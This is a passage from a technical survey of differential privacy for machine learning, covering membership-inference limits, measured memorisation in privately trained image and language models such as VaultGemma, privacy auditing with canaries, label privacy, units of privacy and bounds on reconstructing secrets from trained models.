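An attacker of this kind can guess a record's membership correctly with probability at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε̃)). Lowy and colleagues find that ε̃ can be as small as ε/75. At that ratio, a guarantee of ε = 7.5 gives ε̃ = 0.1, and the attacker is right at most 52.5% of the time.

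That figure comes from a favourable case. The learner picks one option from a short list, with better options exponentially more likely, and the training set has only six records because the calculation becomes impractical for larger ones. The pool includes two extreme outliers. An attacker who knows the other records can easily tell whether an outlier is present, but without that knowledge has trouble working out which outlier caused the effect. In another simulation, with normally distributed data, ε was about 28.5 and ε̃ about 2.14, which still allows the attacker to be right up to 89% of the time. Most of that reduction came from counting only datasets drawn from the pool, which lowered ε from 28.5 to 5. The attacker's uncertainty lowered it further to 2.14.

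Lowy and colleagues also simulated adding Gaussian noise to the average of 100 records. An ε of 10 for the pool became an ε̃ below 0.9, but they used δ = 0.01, which is far too large for 100 records. None of the simulations involved DP-SGD. The results make it plausible that an attacker's ignorance of the other records protects privacy a great deal, but they don't include a number that a neural network developer could use.

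### Attackers with harder goals

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, keep the ordinary guarantee and ask what it implies for an attacker who wants to recover a record's contents. Their limit depends on ε and on the attacker's chance of success without seeing the model. For a single guess about a single record, under pure ε-DP for replacing a record, it is equivalent to

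odds of success with the model ≤ e^ε × odds of success without it

The odds limit for membership also applies to guesses about content. A guess at a random nine-digit number has a prior probability of one in a billion of being right. The chance of recovering the number is at most about 55 in a billion at ε = 4, and at most 2.4% at ε = 17. An approximate guarantee adds δ to the limit, and at ε = 4 a δ of 10^(−5) would be far larger than the 55-in-a-billion term.

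People do not choose nine-digit passwords at random, though. Swanberg and colleagues assume that a few are very popular, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. The most common password then has a prior of about 11%, and the limit on an attacker's chance of guessing it is 25% at ε = 1 and 87% at ε = 4. The same ε gives strong protection to a random secret and little to a common one, which an attacker could often guess anyway.

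Their limit extends to many records at once. The attacker does no better overall than if each guess were an independent coin flip that succeeds with the highest probability the single-record limit allows. Suppose an attacker tries to learn one attribute with ten equally likely values for each of 1,000 people. Guessing blindly would get about 100 right. At ε = 1, the single-record limit is about 23%, so the attacker can expect at most about 232 correct guesses, and the chance of more than 280 is below 1%.

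### What a weaker attacker costs

The analysis by Swanberg and colleagues holds even if the attacker knows any number of other records completely, but it requires the targets' data to be independent of one another. Two siblings' genetic records are not independent, because learning about one helps an attacker guess the other. The developer must also estimate the attacker's prior. For names in emails, Swanberg and colleagues used a language model to estimate how predictable each name was from the surrounding text. An attacker who knew the people involved would have better odds at the start, and could have better odds at the end as a result.

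Dropping the assumption that the attacker knows the other records weakens the guarantee further. If a hospital publishes the exact average income of 100 patients, a stranger learns almost nothing about the income of one patient, Alice, but anyone who knows the other 99 incomes can calculate hers exactly. Lowy and colleagues prove more generally that some learners limit the less informed attacker they consider to at most a two-thirds chance of being right, yet are not ε-DP for any finite ε.

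An attacker may also learn more over time. Ordinary differential privacy guarantees add up, so a hospital that publishes two models, each with ε = 1, has a total ε of at most 2. Practical membership privacy has no such rule, because the first model may reduce the uncertainty on which the second model's guarantee depends. A data breach could also reduce that uncertainty years later, when the hospital can no longer take back a published model. Lowy and colleagues therefore advise against using their definition in place of differential privacy, and offer it as a way to understand what a given ε means in practice.

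## Memorisation and leakage measured in privately trained models

The limits given so far are upper bounds, and a real model may leak far less than they allow. Measurements show how much less. Measured leakage above a bound would also show that the bound is wrong, or that a piece of training software does not deliver the ε its developer claims. An experiment can detect such errors only if the bound is low enough to exceed and the examples or attacks are strong enough to exceed it. Several published experiments fail one of these conditions, so their agreement with the theory is weaker evidence than it looks.

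### The 500 most memorised images in CIFAR-100

Ravikumar and colleagues tested their theorem on the images that ordinary training memorises most. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, and they picked the 500 with the highest memorisation scores in Feldman and Zhang's published results. For each training run, they combined a random half of these 500 with the other 49,500 images and trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, with DP-SGD for 20 passes through the data. They trained 240 models, 40 at each of six values of ε (1, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50), with δ = 10^(−5). At each ε, about 20 models had trained on any given one of the 500 images and about 20 had not, so its memorisation score can be estimated by Feldman and Zhang's method.

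The average score of the 500 images rose with ε and stayed far below 1 − e^(−ε) at every setting. Only the 40 models with ε = 1 provide a useful test of the bound, which caps the score there at 0.632 (or 0.462 in its tighter form). In the other five settings, ε is at least 10, so the cap is at least 0.99995, and no score can exceed 1.

Even at ε = 1, this is a weak test, because the theorem limits each image's score separately and an average over 500 images could hide a violation. If one image had a true score of 0.7 and the rest had scores of zero, the average would be 0.0014. Scores for single images would also be inconclusive, because with 20 runs on each side the standard error of one score can be as large as 0.16. The companion limit, (e^ε − 1)q, would be a much stricter test for images with unlikely labels, but checking it requires p and q separately, not just their difference.

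Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that the low scores support an earlier observation that the analysis of DP-SGD may be overly conservative. I doubt that real photographs, even unusual ones, can show this, because the analysis covers the worst possible record. Audits with specially built records, described below, come much closer to the proven ε.

### Planted text in a fine-tuned language model

Che and colleagues used much smaller values of ε, seven in all, from 0.05 to 16. They fine-tuned (continued training) Pythia-410m, an open language model with 410 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, with the clipping and noise of DP-SGD. The text contained short secret strings planted in one, two, four or eight copies, with 32 strings for each of the 28 combinations of ε and number of copies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how much a string's presence in the data improved the model's prediction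 of it. The average score for every combination was within 0.006 of zero, and no attempt to extract a string succeeded.

Che and colleagues point out that most of these settings are weak tests of the cap. At ε = 1 the cap for a single copy is 0.46, so a score near zero is far below it. They identified eight settings where the cap is at most 0.2 but more than three standard errors above zero: all four copy counts at ε = 0.05, up to four copies at ε = 0.1, and one copy at ε = 0.25. The score did not exceed the cap in any of them. In the strictest setting, one copy at ε = 0.05, the cap is 0.025 and the measured score was −0.0058, with a standard error of 0.0030.

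They also fine-tuned the model without clipping or noise, and memorisation returned. Setting those scores beside the exact caps for several copies shows what the eight settings could have caught:

| Copies | Score without privacy | Cap at ε = 0.05 | Cap at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 0.095 | 0.181 |
| 8 | 0.552 | 0.181 | 0.330 |

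If a bug had stopped the software from adding any noise, the scores would have been roughly those in the second column, which exceed the cap only for four and eight copies at ε = 0.05 and eight copies at ε = 0.1. Two of these three cases are among the eight settings. In the other six settings, a model with no privacy protection would also have passed, because ordinary fine-tuning hardly memorises a string that appears once or twice in the training data.

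The experiment gives the cap real but narrow support. It can't test the tighter limit that comes from analysing DP-SGD directly, because at ε = 0.05 that limit is about 0.007 under the Gaussian approximation, only about two standard errors from zero.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters, which Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD on the same 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) as its Gemma 2 models. The paper reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^(−10) for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. One sequence may hold several short documents, and a long document may run over several sequences. The sampling could also select the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate record. At ε = 2 the cap on a memorisation score is 0.762 for text in one sequence and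 0.999 for text in seven.

Google tested its Gemma models for memorisation by taking about a million samples of the training text, giving each model 50 tokens from each sample, and comparing its continuation with the 50 tokens that came next. A sample counted as exactly memorised if all 50 tokens matched, and as approximately memorised if the continuation was within an edit distance of 10%. All the Gemma models trained without privacy had detectable memorisation, though newer ones had less. VaultGemma had no detectable memorisation, even though Google trained it with the older Gemma 2 recipe.

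This test could have produced evidence against the guarantee. Suppose models that never saw a certain passage would continue it word for word one time in a billion. If the passage appears in a single training sequence, the guarantee limits that probability to 7.5 in a billion. Over a million such passages, the expected number of matches is at most 0.0075, so even one match on unpredictable, unrepeated text would have been strong evidence of a fault.

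The test can still miss a good deal:

- **Rare cases.** Finding nothing in a million random samples is compatible with a true rate of about three in a million. The training data amount to about 12.7 billion sequences, so that rate would still mean tens of thousands of memorised sequences.
- **Text that the model has learned but does not produce.** If training on a passage raised the probability of its continuation from one in a billion to one in a thousand, that would break the guarantee by a wide margin. Yet the model would nearly always write something else when prompted.
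- **Other prompts.** An attacker need not start from the true preceding text.
- **Membership.** An attacker who compares how probable the model finds two texts may learn which one was in the data without extracting either.

VaultGemma may also reproduce less text than the other Gemma models partly because it is a weaker model, which would have this effect whatever the reason for its weakness.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound on ε

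Privacy audits test for leakage more aggressively. The auditor includes a specially made example, called a canary, in some training runs but not others, then attacks the resulting models. The auditor then uses the two-way inequalities to convert the attack's error rates into a lower bound on ε. In the earlier example, a false positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 5% implied that ε is at least 2.77.

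Those rates are estimates from a limited number of runs, so auditors normally replace each one with an upper confidence limit. Suppose the 20% came from 100 runs without the canary and the 5% from 100 runs with it. The true rates could plausibly be as high as 29.2% and 11.3%. Each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. Putting them into the formula gives ln(0.708/0.113), so the auditor can claim only that ε is at least 1.84.

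| Runs with the canary and without it | Lower bound on ε, 20% false positives and 5% misses | Lower bound on ε, no errors at all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 1.84 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 of each | 2.47 | 5.60 |
| Unlimited | 2.77 | No limit |

The last column shows that proving a large ε takes many runs. Even an attacker who makes no mistakes in 2,000 runs proves only that ε is at least 5.60. Proving that a learner exceeds ε = 8 would take about 11,000 runs of each kind without an error.

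### From thousands of training runs to one

Early audits needed many training runs. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to a 2020 study in which Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea planted poisoned data and retrained repeatedly. In 2021 Nasr and colleagues published the first tight audit of DP-SGD, using an attacker who sees every training step. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues later fitted a Gaussian curve to the attack results, which made better use of the data but still took thousands of runs.

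In 2023 Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to audit privacy with a single training run by treating each of many canaries as a separate experiment. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether it joins the training data, trains once, and then guesses which canaries were included, abstaining on doubtful ones if they wish. If the learner is ε-DP, the number of correct guesses tends to be no higher than if each guess were independently correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

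Suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and all of them are right. Independent guesses would all be right at least 1% of the time only if each had at least a 95.5% chance of being right, or odds of about 21 to 1. This means ε is at least 3.05 with 99% confidence. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.99 for δ = 10^(−5). An audit with 100 guesses therefore can't refute a claim of ε = 4, however badly the model leaks.

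Audits usually detect much less leakage when the attacker can only query the finished model than when the attacker sees every noisy gradient, as the privacy proofs assume. According to Panda and colleagues, a 2023 auditing method gave a lower bound on ε of about 1.3 for an image network with a proven ε of 4 when the attacker saw only the final model.

### How close audits come to the proven ε

Counting correct guesses discards information, because a canary that barely crosses the attacker's threshold counts as much as one that crosses it by a wide margin. Agrawal and colleagues use the scores themselves. Each of their canaries has a gradient that points along a single weight and has the maximum length that clipping allows, so the noisy gradient for that weight gives the auditor one number per step, as in the simplified problem used to analyse DP-SGD directly. The auditor adds these numbers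 over the whole run to get one score per canary.

The scores of absent canaries follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and those of present canaries follow one shifted to the right and slightly wider. In the main experiment, the network trains for 2,500 steps with a sampling rate of 0.082 and σ = 2.62. This puts the two centres about 1.56 standard deviations apart, close to the μ of 1.67 that corresponds to ε = 8. The auditor estimates the centres and widths from the scores, finds all pairs of curves that fit the data at 95% confidence, and reports the smallest ε that any of these pairs implies.

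Agrawal and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 8 and 5,000 canaries. Their audit gave a lower bound of 6.65, or 83% of the proven value. The 2023 method gave 3.33 on the same task, and a refinement by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, which counts guesses but uses the whole trade-off curve, gave 4.70. Agrawal and colleagues then put three mistakes into the training code while still claiming ε = 8:

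| Training code | True ε | 2023 method | Trade-off curve | Two normal curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise calibrated to half the real clipping length | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as the accounting assumed | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the sampling rate that the accounting assumed | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

An audit detects a mistake when its lower bound on ε exceeds the claimed value of 8. The new method detected all three mistakes, the trade-off curve detected two, and the 2023 method detected none. A weak audit can therefore miss a mistake in a learner whose real ε is almost three times the claimed value.

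The new method gives a stronger result than the older ones, but its 95% confidence assumes that the scores are normally distributed, while the older methods hold for any distribution. Agrawal and colleagues checked this assumption by simulation and found a close fit. A bug that changed the shape of the distribution could still make the audit's result wrong.

Reaching 83% also requires a canary unlike any real record and an attacker who watches every training step. The result shows that the proven ε for DP-SGD is nearly tight against the attacker the proof assumes. Ravikumar and colleagues found scores far below the cap, probably because photographs are much less conspicuous than the worst case.

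Better canaries help weaker attackers too. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a method for optimising canary images to be as detectable as possible. At larger values of ε, these images gave higher lower bounds in single-run audits than random or mislabelled images. At ε = 1 the gains were inconsistent, probably because the noise hides most of the signal.

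### Audits of language models

Panda and colleagues audited language models using only the finished model. The attacker can see the probabilities the model gives to each token but not the model's weights or the training steps. Each canary is a string of random tokens followed by one secret token, and the attacker guesses "member" when the model gives the secret token a high probability. The auditor makes 1,000 canaries and plants about half of them in the training data.

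The lower bound on ε found by the audits depended mostly on the choice of secret token. With randomly chosen secrets, audits of GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) gave an average lower bound of 0.09, compared with a proven ε of 4. With secrets that were new to the model's vocabulary and appeared in no other training text, the average rose to 0.97. The highest lower bound for any model was 1.29, which corresponds to roughly 85 correct guesses out of 100. All these lower bounds are at 95% confidence.

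| Model, with new-token canaries | Lower bound on ε (proven ε = 4) |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.40 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.29 |

Better language models were easier to audit. Pythia-160M, which gave the lowest figure, also trained very poorly under DP-SGD.

The results also depend on repetition. In the main experiments, each canary had a 0.1 probability of joining the batch at each of 1,000 steps, so the model trained on it about 100 times. When Panda and colleagues cut training to 10 steps and adjusted the noise to keep ε at 4, the model trained on each canary about once and the lower bound on ε fell to 0. Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so an audit of this kind would probably detect no leakage from pretraining, whatever the true ε.

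Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, show how misleading such a null result can be. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, another small Google model, on emails from the energy company Enron, using DP-SGD with a noise level σ of only 1/256, which gives almost no formal protection. The proven μ was about 13,000, and about 572 even under the more favourable assumption that each email is used in training five times.

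Most audits made the model look fairly safe. Mitchell and colleagues planted 3,000 canaries once each in the training data and held out 3,000 similar ones for comparison. Their threshold for concern was a measured μ of 1.35, which corresponds to an attacker who finds 75% of members and wrongly flags 25% of non-members. Random tokens, real emails held out of training, made-up personal details and the rare token pairs that Panda and colleagues had used all stayed below it. The only canaries that crossed it were emails that Mitchell and colleagues had generated with a language model at a high temperature, which makes its word choice more erratic. These emails read almost like real ones but are odd enough to stand out, and a small model can still learn them.

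An audit with any of the older canaries would have passed a model with a proven μ in the hundreds. The new canaries show only that the leak is worse than 1.35, and a better attack might find far more. Mitchell and colleagues call a low audit result necessary but often not sufficient for privacy, and also recommend formal methods such as DP-SGD. Because the audit result is a lower bound on ε, it can't replace a proven ε in the cap on memorisation. A developer who measured ε = 1 and proved ε = 4 still has a cap of 0.964 on the score, or about 0.35 from the Gaussian analysis.

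### Auditing a model that someone else trained

All of these audits need control over the training data, which outsiders don't have. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, audit a finished model using text known to be in its training data and other text known not to be. The two collections may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model, as Erlingsson and colleagues illustrated with their marked images. For example, if the known members are books from before 2020 and the known non-members are books from after 2023, an auditor could tell them apart by vocabulary alone.

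Their correction first estimates, from the text alone, how likely each item is to be a member, then discounts the attacker's correct guesses by the share that this estimate could explain. In a simulation where the true μ was 2/3, the uncorrected audit overstated the leakage once the two collections differed enough, while the corrected audit never did.

After 150 passes of ordinary fine-tuning on a GPT-2 model, the corrected lower bound on μ was between 0.67 and 0.76, compared with 1.86 before correction. The correction can also reduce the bound to 0. This happened when Cebere and colleagues compared Enron emails with messages from a spam collection, as an earlier study had done, because a classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly without using the language model.

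Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*, avoid the mismatch by using random strings that already occur in common training data, such as cryptographic hashes, SSH keys (codes for logging in to a remote computer) and shortened web addresses. Anyone can generate more strings in the same format, so an auditor who knows that certain strings were in the training data can produce unlimited non-members that differ from them only by chance, without retraining the model.

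## What the limit does not promise

Differential privacy limits how much one record adds to an attacker's chance of success. How much protection that gives depends on what counts as a record, what the attacker could have guessed anyway, and whether the learner satisfies the definition. Differential privacy does not support the broader promise, which a software vendor might make, that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. NIST published its guidelines partly to help organisations judge such claims.

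### Facts learned from other people's records

A low memorisation score does not mean that a label is secret. The typical ship photo in the earlier example had a score of only 0.02, but models trained without it gave the right label in 97% of runs, so anyone who can query such a model will probably learn the label.

In an example from the December 2023 draft of NIST's guidelines, a private analysis of sales might show that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone could then infer that a particular Joe probably does, even if he has never bought a coffee. An older definition of disclosure, which the draft traces to Tore Dalenius, counted this kind of improved guess as a privacy loss. According to the draft, nobody can generally meet that standard while using statistics to learn about the world.

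This problem led to a dispute about label privacy, the weaker guarantee in which neighbouring datasets differ in one label and the inputs are public. A typical use is online advertising, where the description of an ad is public but whether someone clicked on it is private. Busa-Fekete and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that an attacker can run the trained model on the public training inputs and read its predictions.

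*Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tests this attack on models trained with label privacy. One CIFAR-10 model with ε = 0.1 classified 87.6% of new images correctly, and the attack recovered 86.9% of the private labels. That model's training method starts from an earlier model's guess about each label. Models trained without such guesses were only 14% to 19% accurate at the same ε, and the attack was about as inaccurate on them.

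Wu and colleagues prove that no ε above zero can guarantee a limit below 100% on the accuracy of such attacks. In one of their constructions, there are two kinds of input, and all inputs of the same kind have the same label. Each person randomises their label as in Warner's survey, and the learner takes a majority vote for each kind. At ε = 0.1, people report their true label only 52.5% of the time, but with 10,000 people for each kind, the true label wins by about 500 votes on average, or five standard deviations. The model will almost certainly predict all 20,000 labels correctly, and removing one person would make almost no difference.

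Label privacy does limit how much an attacker can outperform the Bayes classifier, the best possible predictor of labels from the inputs alone. Wu and colleagues show that if each label is independent of the other records, this gain is at most 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε), which equals tanh(ε/2). At ε = 0.1, the gain is at most 5 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues also tested the attack on data from the advertising company Criteo, where about 97% of the labels are "no click". An attacker who always answers "no click" is right that often without learning anything about anyone, so the researchers gave more weight to correctly guessed clicks. By this measure, the attack at ε = 2 did worse than their estimate of the Bayes classifier, although it still got about 97% of the labels right.

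Both sides accept that the attack works. Busa-Fekete and colleagues see a privacy loss that comes partly from publishing the inputs and that label privacy cannot prevent. Wu and colleagues do not count a recovered label as a violation if someone could have predicted it equally well without using that label. Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024), in *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, take a similar view of attacks that reconstruct records. They propose a measure that counts only how much better an attacker does on people in the training data than on other people from the same population.

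Comparing an attacker with the Bayes classifier is a sensible way to measure what training on someone's record leaked. However, few real attackers have the Bayes classifier, and a good model may be the closest thing to it they can get. An advertiser who could not predict clicks without the model may predict them well with it, even though the measured gain is zero. A smaller ε does not help someone who objects to being predictable. They would need the developer to restrict what the model predicts or who can use it.

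If the inputs are private too, ordinary differential privacy protects labels better than label privacy does. An attacker who doesn't know a CIFAR-10 image can guess its label correctly only 10% of the time, and ordinary differential privacy limits the gain over that 10%. Under label privacy, the model may reveal the image, and the attacker can then infer the label from it.

### One person, many records

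The same ε can describe very different protection, depending on the unit of privacy. The draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (final version by Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) says that the privacy parameters and the unit together define the guarantee, and it describes neighbouring datasets as differing in one individual's data. Most research on private training uses a single record as the unit. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) does too, but notes that a meaningful unit must include all data containing information about one person or one secret.

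Three units are common in machine learning. The last column shows what each would cover for Alice, who wrote 40 of the emails in a company's training data.

| Guarantee | Neighbouring datasets differ in | Covered for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Record-level | One training example, here an email | One email |
| Sequence-level | One stretch of text of a fixed length | Part of a long email, or several short ones |
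| User-level | Everything from one person | All 40 emails |

If the guarantee is ε = 0.1 for each email, the chance of any event can change by at most 0.050 when the company adds or removes one of them. If it adds or removes all 40, the chance can change by at most 0.865, because the cap for several copies also holds for different records. A user-level guarantee with ε = 0.1 would limit the change from all 40 to 0.050.

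With an approximate guarantee, δ grows much faster than ε as the number of records increases. The standard conversion, which Che and colleagues use, turns an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record into a guarantee of kε and δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for k records. If ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−5) for one record, then ε = 10 and δ = 0.128 for ten records. That δ would allow a learner to publish all ten records in one run out of eight.

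A sequence-level guarantee, like VaultGemma's, is also hard to translate into protection for a person. Someone whose only text is one short post, packed into a sequence with other people's text, gets the full guarantee, while a prolific blogger may fill thousands of sequences and get a much weaker one.

*User-level* training applies DP-SGD to people instead of examples. The learner samples people at random, combines the gradients from each person's records, and clips each combined gradient before adding noise. The usual privacy accounting then applies, with each person counted as one example. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, lists user-level algorithms among the important topics that people often overlook.

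Even a user-level guarantee usually covers only what a person contributed, not what others wrote about them. If twenty colleagues mention Alice's diagnosis in their emails, removing Alice's own emails leaves all twenty mentions in the data. To protect the diagnosis itself, the developer would have to find every record that mentions it and treat them all as one unit.

### When members resemble each other

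The limit on membership inference assumes that adding or removing the target leaves the other records unchanged. Humphries and colleagues studied a game in which this assumption fails because all the training records come from one group, such as the patients of one hospital, and the non-members come from other groups. The attacker doesn't know which group supplied the training data.

In one experiment, researchers used a clustering algorithm to split US census records into two groups with different characteristics. They trained networks with DP-SGD on 10,000 records from one group, then tested standard attacks on those records and 10,000 from the other group. At ε = 1 and above, the attacks' advantage was close to the maximum of 1, although the limit for one record at ε = 1 is 0.46. The researchers also found an advantage of about 1 on a smaller set of criminal-justice records, but at ε =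 10, where the limit of 0.9999 rules out almost nothing.

In this game, changing a person's membership can change every record in the data. Humphries and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each group consists of n copies of a single record, so switching groups changes all n records. The ratio between an output's probabilities under the two groups is then limited only by e^(nε). With 10,000 records, even ε = 0.01 gives a limit of e^100, which is too large to be useful.

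Milder differences between groups also helped the attacks. When Humphries and colleagues trained a model only on women's census records at ε = 0.01, the attack's advantage was similar to its advantage against a model trained without differential privacy on equal numbers of men and women. They also tested heart-disease records from four hospitals, with 123 to 303 patients each. Attacks did much better against a model trained on one hospital's records than against one trained on a random mixture. The increase was smaller for a large set of Texas hospital records.

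Part of this success has little to do with whether an example was in the training data. The attacks label an example a member when the model's loss on it is low, so they also pick out people whose outcomes are easy to predict. In the census data, women's incomes were easier to predict than men's. When men made up three quarters or more of the training data, the attacks' advantage could fall below zero.

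In the heart-disease test, the advantage slightly exceeded the limit even when the hospitals were mixed at random. Humphries and colleagues attribute this to the limit's assumption that sampling is with replacement. The attack may also have contributed, because it chooses its threshold using the distribution of the losses. If these are the losses of the same 303 members and 617 non-members it is tested on, the best threshold gives an advantage of about 0.04 on average even if the model reveals nothing, which is above the limit for any ε below about 0.09.

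Humphries and colleagues emphasise that their results do not show a flaw in differential privacy. Suppose Alice is a patient at a hospital that trains a model on all its patients, and an attacker accuses everyone who resembles them of being in the training data. If Alice withdraws her record, the attacker will still accuse her, this time wrongly. Her p and q are both close to 1, so including her record makes almost no difference. The accusation may still harm her, but differential privacy does not prevent it, because adding enough noise to hide one record does not hide patterns shared by thousands of patients.

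Whether to count this as leakage depends on the purpose. An auditor wants to know what the training process leaked, so the audit correction by Cebere and colleagues removes such evidence. But a patient deciding whether to worry about an insurer has good reason to include it.

If only a few records depend on each other, the limit weakens by a known amount. For a family of four who always take part together, the limit at ε = 1 rises from 0.462 to 0.865.

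### Recovering the content of a record

Membership is sometimes public. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the example of a social network, where people can usually see who takes part and the harm would come from an attacker recovering someone's private photos or messages. Differential privacy also limits this kind of attack. As in the odds limit of Swanberg and colleagues, the limit depends on how easily the attacker could guess the secret without the model.

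Let κ (kappa) be the attacker's best chance of naming the secret before seeing the model. If the learner did not train on the record, the model contains no further information about the secret, so the attacker still succeeds with probability at most κ. Putting κ in place of q in the two-way inequalities gives a limit that Che and colleagues prove for pure ε-DP:

probability of recovering the secret ≤ min(1, e^ε κ, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − κ))

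The attacker can send the model any number of prompts but must finish with a list of at most m candidates. If m is more than one, κ is the total probability of the m likeliest candidates. For a single guess, the limits are:

| Secret | Guess without the model | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random six-digit code | 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 7.4 in a million | 55 in a million |
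| Random four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 0.027% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Birthday, if all 365 days are equally likely | 0.27% | 0.74% | 2.0% | 15.0% |
| One of four equally likely values | 25% | 68% | 90% | 98.6% |

Some learners reach the limit of 90% for four equally likely values at ε = 2. With the record in the data, one such learner publishes the true value in 86.5% of runs and a random one of the four values in the rest. Without the record, it always publishes a random one of the four. Each wrong value is e² times as likely without the record as with it, which is the most that ε = 2 allows.

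The odds limit of Swanberg and colleagues gives a lower figure, 71%, for the same secret at ε = 2. The difference arises because their ε covers replacing a record, while this example needs a guarantee only for adding or removing one.

A δ of 10^(−5) raises the limit for the six-digit code at ε = 2 from 7.4 to 17.4 in a million. The Gaussian analysis of DP-SGD gives tighter limits. At μ = 0.50, which matches ε = 2, they are about 11 in a million for the code and 43% for the secret with four values.

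Che and colleagues also work out how unpredictable a secret has to be. To keep the chance of recovery below a level τ of at most 50%, it is enough that the secret has

ε log₂ e + log₂(m/τ)

bits of min-entropy, a measure based on the probability of its likeliest value. For a single guess at ε = 2 and τ = 1%, this is 9.5 bits, or about 740 equally likely values. In an experiment with a learner that published noisy counts at ε = 1, an attacker with four guesses recovered a 2.5-bit secret 41% of the time and a 10-bit secret 1% of the time. The 41% is consistent with the guarantee, because the attacker could have guessed that secret 35.5% of the time without the learner.

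The attacker's other knowledge also counts towards κ. If a colleague's email in the same dataset quotes Alice's code, the code is no longer hard to guess, so the guarantee for Alice's record does little to protect it.

The NIST draft overlooks guessing when it argues that a re-identification attack cannot succeed without a person's data and therefore will not succeed with it. Under pure differential privacy, this follows if q, the attack's chance of success without the data, is exactly 0. But attackers can guess many personal facts correctly without the data, which makes q greater than 0.

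Kulynych and colleagues use the learner's full trade-off curve to prove the same form of limit for attacks that re-identify someone, infer an attribute or reconstruct a whole record. The attacker's gain over guessing is never more than the highest possible membership advantage. For the state-level data from the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10^(−10), they find that this gain is at most 52 percentage points, while a standard conversion from ε gives a limit of more than 99 points.

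These are averages over the people the attacker might face, so they can be low even when some people are at high risk. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, guessing "healthy" for everyone is right 99.99% of the time. No attack can then raise average accuracy by more than 0.01 percentage points, even if the model has no privacy protection and reveals every patient's diagnosis.

Some models reveal membership without revealing content. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each record is a row of random bits. The algorithm splits each row into pairs and publishes only whether the two bits in each pair are equal. An attacker who already has a row can check whether it matches a published one. With 1,000 rows of 100 bits, the chance that a row from outside the data matches any of them is less than one in a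 trillion. But nobody can recover noticeably more than half the bits of an unknown row, because each published answer leaves two equally likely possibilities for its pair.

Reconstructing whole images was hard in practice too. Hayes and colleagues attacked models using the noisy gradients from every training step. Their attack began to work only when ε was between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. They then built a stronger attack that used prior information about the target, and its success nearly matched the theoretical limit. The high thresholds therefore reflect how hard it is to reconstruct an image from scratch. An attacker with a short list of candidates could succeed at a much smaller ε.

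### Low scores without privacy

Differential privacy limits every memorisation score, but a learner with low scores may not be differentially private. Suppose all models label a photo correctly, whether or not they trained on it, so p and q are both 1 and the score is 0. If models that trained on the photo give the label a probability of 0.999 and other models give it 0.8, an attacker who sees these probabilities can tell every time whether the photo was in the data. The score is still 0 because it depends only on whether the label is correct.

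Scores also describe only the dataset they were measured on. A hospital might find no memorisation among its current patients, then retrain with one new patient who has a very rare condition and produce a model that memorises that patient's diagnosis. An ε-DP guarantee would have covered the new patient in advance.

Language models have the same problem. Che and colleagues show that a model can pass audits based on its loss and still release text from its training data.

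### What ε covers

The guarantee describes the probabilities of all the models that a learner might return, so a single file of weights has no ε. The same weights could come from a private learner or a non-private one. An outsider therefore cannot determine ε from a published model and has to rely on the developer's account of the training.

The privacy accounting has to be accurate. In the audits by Agrawal and colleagues, a single mistake in setting the noise raised the true ε from 8 to 22. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also mention attackers who exploit computing time or memory use. If an unusual record slows training, an attacker who can time the run may detect the record however much noise the learner adds to the gradients.

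Developers can easily leave tuning out of the stated privacy guarantee. They usually train several models with different settings and publish the best one. *How to DP-fy ML* treats private tuning as part of a full statement of the guarantee. The discarded runs can affect the guarantee even if the developer uses public test data to choose between the models.

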